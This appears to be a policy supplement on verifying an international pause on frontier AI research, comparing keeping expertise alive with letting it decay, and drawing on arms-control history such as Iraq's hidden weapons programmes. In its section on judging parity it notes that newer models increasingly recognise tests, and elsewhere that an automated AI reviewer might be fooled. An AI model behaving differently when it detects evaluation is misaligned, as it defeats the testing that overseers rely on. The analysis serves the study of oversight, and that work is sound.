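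Deleting the leading companies' models would leave open-weight models in circulation. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, on a ranking based on which answers people prefer. The ranking doesn't measure research ability, so the gap in research could be larger. But anyone violating the pause would still have a capable assistant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware.

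Some of a deleted model's abilities may survive in models distilled from it. Governments would have more success if they stopped the release of the most capable models' weights before a pause began.

### Keeping some skills and letting others lapse

A treaty could protect expertise in evaluation (testing what models can do), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and verification, while letting skills in large-scale training or chipmaking lapse.

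Under IFP's more limited version of pacing, regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move people and chips into safety work, protection against AI-enabled attacks, or applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP wants to manage the risks of automated research, but a long enough shift might unintentionally cause people to forget how to train models.

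Much safety research could continue under a cap that ended frontier training, because it doesn't need large training runs. Raj reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one week in July. The company considers computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research takes a lot of people's time but few chips.

Safety and capabilities researchers are harder to separate. Between January and September 2026, the time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff moved over. Researchers who can switch to safety within months can presumably switch back. A selective treaty that moved capabilities researchers into safety jobs would preserve much of their general skill, and only their experience with the largest training runs would fade.

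Inspection and safety research also draw on knowledge of training. Inspectors need some experience of it, and people who study the inside of a model benefit from knowing how developers trained it. Evaluation may be easier to separate from training. METR assessed Anthropic's progress without building frontier models itself, but it had access to the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Ten years into a pause, evaluators might have nobody with recent experience to interview.

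Safety researchers could stay in practice by studying existing large models, but a treaty that required deleting the strongest ones would remove the systems most worth studying. Inspectors could instead keep the weights in a guarded facility for approved research, but each government would then have to trust that the other had no copy.

Of the kinds of AI know-how, chipmaking overlaps least with safety research. A researcher can study a model without knowing how to make the chip it runs on, and a small group of chip experts could probably handle inspections. But if governments banned only training chips and kept the plants open for other products, most chipmakers would keep their skills.

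## Verification and trust under each design

Under stewardship, the laboratories stay open, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work when the same people could do either. They also have to judge whether the two countries are still evenly matched. Under engineered decay, the laboratories close or turn to other work, and inspectors have to show that nobody is doing the research anywhere and that the scattered experts have not regrouped.

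Judging whether two countries are level may be the hardest of these tasks to define. Inspectors can count chips, published methods and staff, but not skill. They could test each side's models instead, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists as a way to notice unexplained gains. But researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, newer models increasingly recognise tests, and inspectors can't test a model that a government has hidden. A treaty would probably have to define parity by what inspectors can count and tolerate differences in the rest.

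### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for enforcing a ban on AI research. He based them on the MIRI agreement, but many would also suit rules that allow more research. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project with good security, a known company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who may carry on out of conviction.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
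|---|---:|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, searches | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, review of research plans | Inspectors must already know the organisation |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, data and requests to models | Hidden chips escape them |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms | They delay a cheat but don't show that anyone has stopped |

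Five of the 28, including everything in the last row, discourage or prevent violations rather than reveal them, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

Stewardship would rely mostly on checking declared laboratories and chips. Decay would rely more on searching for covert projects, because a successful ban leaves less open research to inspect. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find such projects. Governments could start using both immediately, while many of the checks on chips still need years of development, or at least a serious research effort. Decay could therefore begin with familiar tools, although these depend heavily on luck.

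For known laboratories, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not have to see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the review ran every time and that nobody had fooled the system. The system's task would be much easier if the treaty banned new training methods, because it would only have to recognise that a method is new. Under Plan A, companies may use new methods that regulators approve, so someone also has to judge how dangerous each one is.

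### Whistleblowers, interviews and auditors

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would produce no fines to share, so a treaty would need its own reward fund. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. But inspectors can't count on someone coming forward. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

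Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors to do with staff at chemical plants. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. That would protect innocent researchers but also make guilty ones less likely to talk. Polygraph tests would add little certainty. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, but scientists have not established that they work for screening.

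The chemical weapons treaty also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Governments may find it too provocative to use against a major rival, so an AI treaty should not depend on such inspections.

Resident auditors have a better record of use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But reactor inspectors watch machines whose design and normal behaviour are well understood, while AI auditors would have to work inside a foreign competitor's laboratory and follow research whose results nobody knows yet.

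Researchers could register their plans before starting experiments, as medical researchers do before clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, since a researcher who skipped registration could not claim to have misunderstood the rules. Registration is limited, however, because people often can't predict where research will lead. Scher's cheapest proposal is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way, but he expects a competent cheat to get around it.

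A METR evaluator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes some of the constraints auditors face even when companies cooperate. METR was preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. It had to justify each question by an obvious link to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything they had learned. During one exercise inside a company, an employee spent three weeks hiding from their own manager how the exercise was going.

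Treaty auditors would have legal powers that METR lacked, but they might work under similar secrecy. An auditor who sees something odd needs to talk to other experts, and METR found new considerations as soon as it could consult more widely. Stewardship would at least ensure that such experts exist.

### Finding a small team among thousands of experts

Estimates of how many researchers matter range from thousands, if they cover only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, if they include every software engineer and all AI chip company employees. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. Governments could keep track of that many people, though it is still a large number to follow in person.

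Suppose a country has 30,000 relevant experts and 300 of them join a secret project. If an interview always exposed a participant, inspectors could choose 300 experts at random and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an interview exposed a participant only 5% of the time, inspectors would need about 6,000 interviews for the same chance. If interviews also cast suspicion on 1% of innocent people, those 6,000 interviews would produce about three real leads and 59 false ones. These rates are invented, but they show why interviews would work best alongside other evidence, such as records of hiring and chip rentals.

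Inspectors would have an easier job under stewardship, because most experts would have known jobs in known laboratories, and it would be easy to notice if 300 of them disappeared. Under decay, this would be harder to notice because people would be changing careers all the time. The list of experts would also go out of date, since a government could train young people who had never worked for an AI company.

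Counting people helps only while people do most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, inspectors will have to monitor what those systems do on every relevant chip. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### When inspection threatens security

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own side win a war or an arms race.

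In their model, one state could secretly arm while another monitors it. In each short period, an attempt to cheat costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

S is the value of the deal that a cheat would lose, and B is how much better off a cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished. With invented values of S = 2, B = 10 and k = 0.2, deterring a state with a 10% chance of success in each period takes at least a 33% chance of detection. If the state's chance of success falls to 5% and nothing else changes, an 11% chance of detection is enough.

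Decay has an advantage in verification because states that have lost the skill to cheat quickly don't need such close inspection. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about countries with little nuclear expertise. But the other side can relax its inspections only if it knows that the skill has gone. Otherwise, it has to plan for a rival that is as capable as ever.

The model also has an upper limit on inspection, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if deterring cheating takes less inspection than that. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

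Iraq is their most relevant case for AI expertise. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept the people who could rebuild them, so the United States wanted very intrusive inspections. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections that most threatened the regime, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

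The people who study training methods at an AI laboratory may also work on military software or know how to break into the company's systems, and a foreign auditor could learn about both. Stewardship requires deep access to a limited number of these laboratories. Decay requires less access to a laboratory that has closed, but the search for a secret team might lead to military bases and intelligence agencies, where governments would resist it most.

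Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The final treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower checks, including a factory sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Scher's automated code review has the same purpose, but forbidden ideas are much harder to recognise than missiles.

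Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic about AI. They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, asking how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on each technology. Nuclear plants can serve either purpose, but they are separate from most other activity, so inspecting them reveals little about anything else. Warships belong to a much broader industry but are easy to recognise. States reached agreements on both, but almost none on technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

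The forecast is mainly about limits on military AI. If a pause stopped every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to work out whether a run was military or civilian. But a close look at the software could still expose secrets about everything it is used for. Research restrictions would be harder to check than limits on training, because small experiments for forbidden and permitted purposes can look alike.

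### How much public research helps a covert project

Plan A removes some of the secrecy by publishing nearly all research. A company that misused an open research centre would then have to outwit anyone who chose to examine the logs, as well as a few overworked auditors, and it could not predict what they would look for. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with two less open arrangements that would also allow research to continue.

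Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site, and American and Chinese auditors send out reports with sensitive parts removed. People still go home, and the project expects any leaks of methods to come mainly through them. RAND also describes the ways to steal algorithmic insights as broad and centred on people. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors have to stay on the site and cannot communicate with anyone outside. The public has to trust whatever the auditors decide. This supplement can't settle how well such containment would work.

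The Plan A author who gave the odds of a great future also estimated how much progress would leak to covert projects in a form they could use:

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
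| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The original table appears to have a heading wrong. It labels 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares of algorithms and data *defended*, which would mean that the most open arrangement protects the most secrets. The transparency plan gives the same numbers as shares leaked, and the totals add up only if that is correct. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training computation, whose results are in the weights. For total transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% is 38.5%, close to the published 38%. The table above therefore gives leaked shares throughout.

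These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The author's totals also assume that algorithms and computation contribute equally to progress. If algorithms and data accounted for 80% of progress, the same leak rates would give totals of about 56% under total transparency and 11% under algorithmic security. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its modelling remains very uncertain.

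By these estimates, full openness gives covert projects more than five times as much progress as algorithmic security does. In the scenario's episode about AI that learns on the job, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the published work could be a huge gift to any covert project. Plan A's defenders reply that regulators would slow the search for new methods and steer companies towards ones that are harder to copy, such as those that need enormous collections of training tasks or specialised hardware. They also expect covert projects to have too few chips to make full use of what leaks.

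The team accepts the leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Outside researchers can correct a regulator only if they can see the evidence. Accepting the leakage is reasonable if inspectors have found nearly all the chips, but much riskier if they haven't. A ban on large-scale research would leave little new progress to leak, although it would not recover anything leaked before the pause.

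*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an advocacy essay drafted with the help of AI systems, objects that somebody still has to interpret the evidence. Missing computing power could be an accounting error or a covert project, and officials may explain it away, as the weapons inspector David Kay warned. The essay accepts that the threat of losing data centres discourages deliberate cheating, but argues that it doesn't prevent self-deception. Its remedy is a code of conduct for officials, which seems a weak safeguard against self-deception. Public evidence would at least let others challenge a convenient explanation.

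Opposition from companies and the US government could also prevent this much openness. The METR evaluator supports it but thinks a weaker system built on independent auditors is more likely. A Plan A author suggests a compromise that would require companies to publish their methods but grant them temporary patents. Patents might protect the companies' income but would not stop a secret state project.

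Openness could make inspection cheaper, which in Gan's model helps a pause last longer. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate from the Plan A team that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Two governments could afford that, but the estimate doesn't account for the political difficulty of letting a rival's inspectors in.

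### Experts who go abroad

A ban on research gives experts a reason to move somewhere that allows it. MIRI acknowledges that there are relatively few frontier researchers, and that if even a handful moved to a country outside the agreement, they could disproportionately help that country's AI programme.

Under MIRI's proposal, people would still be barred from assisting forbidden research while abroad, and those who did so would risk arrest. Governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries, as the United States already does with staff at some scientific agencies. MIRI also wants governments to fund jobs in safer research, which would make these experts more expensive for other countries to hire. Threatening researchers with arrest without funding such jobs could easily backfire, since a researcher who fears prosecution and has no income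 may decide to leave the country early.

Such jobs have been tried in the former Soviet Union and Iraq. MIRI's drafters used the centre for Soviet weapons scientists as a model. According to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), officials at the centre agreed that its grants did not necessarily support scientists full-time. The grants therefore gave funders some contact with scientists but did not account for the scientists' whole working week. An AI programme that paid people for two days a week would have the same gap.

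Iraq kept its weapons scientists after it stopped making the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Securing WMD Expertise* reports that most of them worked for the country's military-industrial and atomic energy commissions. The American-led invasion of 2003 broke up the state that had employed them. That December, the United States announced a two-year programme to employ them in rebuilding Iraq and keep them from working for "countries of concern", according to the State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003).

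Some scientists had already left by then. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*, the former UN inspector Jonathan Tucker warned that the programme might be "too little, too late". He said key scientists had gone to Syria, Sudan and other countries, and the former head of Iraq's long-range missile programme had reportedly fled to Iran.

The United States did not know how many scientists it needed to reach. The Washington Times (2003) reported that officials believed hundreds might be eligible, while other estimates ran into the thousands. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* gives Tucker's figure of more than a thousand people with doctorates who had trained in weapons work. By January 2005, about 120 scientists had found other work through the programme, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons*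 (2005).

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures, because the total is unknown and some scientists might have stayed in civilian work anyway. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, found large sums in official plans but could not establish how much went towards employing scientists. Taking part could also be dangerous because the institution was linked to the occupying forces, according to an oral history from the United States Institute of Peace.

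AI researchers would not face a war zone, and a planned pause could have jobs ready before it began. But paying 20,000 people a hypothetical average of $300,000 a year would cost $6 billion annually, slightly more than the United States spent each year to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. Many frontier researchers earn far more than $300,000.

Re-employment would also give inspectors regular contact with people they might otherwise lose track of. The State Department described its worldwide programmes as a way both to gain access to former weapons scientists and to redirect them permanently. The payments in Iraq also helped scientists stay in touch with American colleagues.

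### How each design looks to a rival

Under stewardship, a government can see its rival's experts at work and learn who they are. It can also see that they could restart quickly. It could mistake a practice training run for preparation to leave the pause, as with the nuclear rehearsals that worried Ford. It could misread the hiring of 2,000 engineers for safety research in the same way. Equal staffing limits, advance notice of large exercises and observers from both countries would make such mistakes less likely. The observers would also learn much about how the other side works, which would help keep the two sides level but alarm anyone who wanted to preserve an American lead.

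A ban makes a violation easier to recognise. If inspectors find a team doing prohibited research, they don't have to decide whether the work was good for safety. This advantage depends on a clear list of prohibited topics, and it weakens as more work falls into the controlled category. A ban also does little to reassure a government when inspectors find nothing. Before the Iraq War, American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding weapons programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did not persuade them that the programmes had ended.

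Washington or Beijing could reason the same way about AI researchers who had dropped out of sight. A shared register of experts, with funded civilian jobs that the other side's inspectors could visit, would give each government some evidence of what the other's researchers were doing. Because such jobs preserve some skill, the two governments would be accepting a smaller loss of expertise in exchange for being able to verify it.
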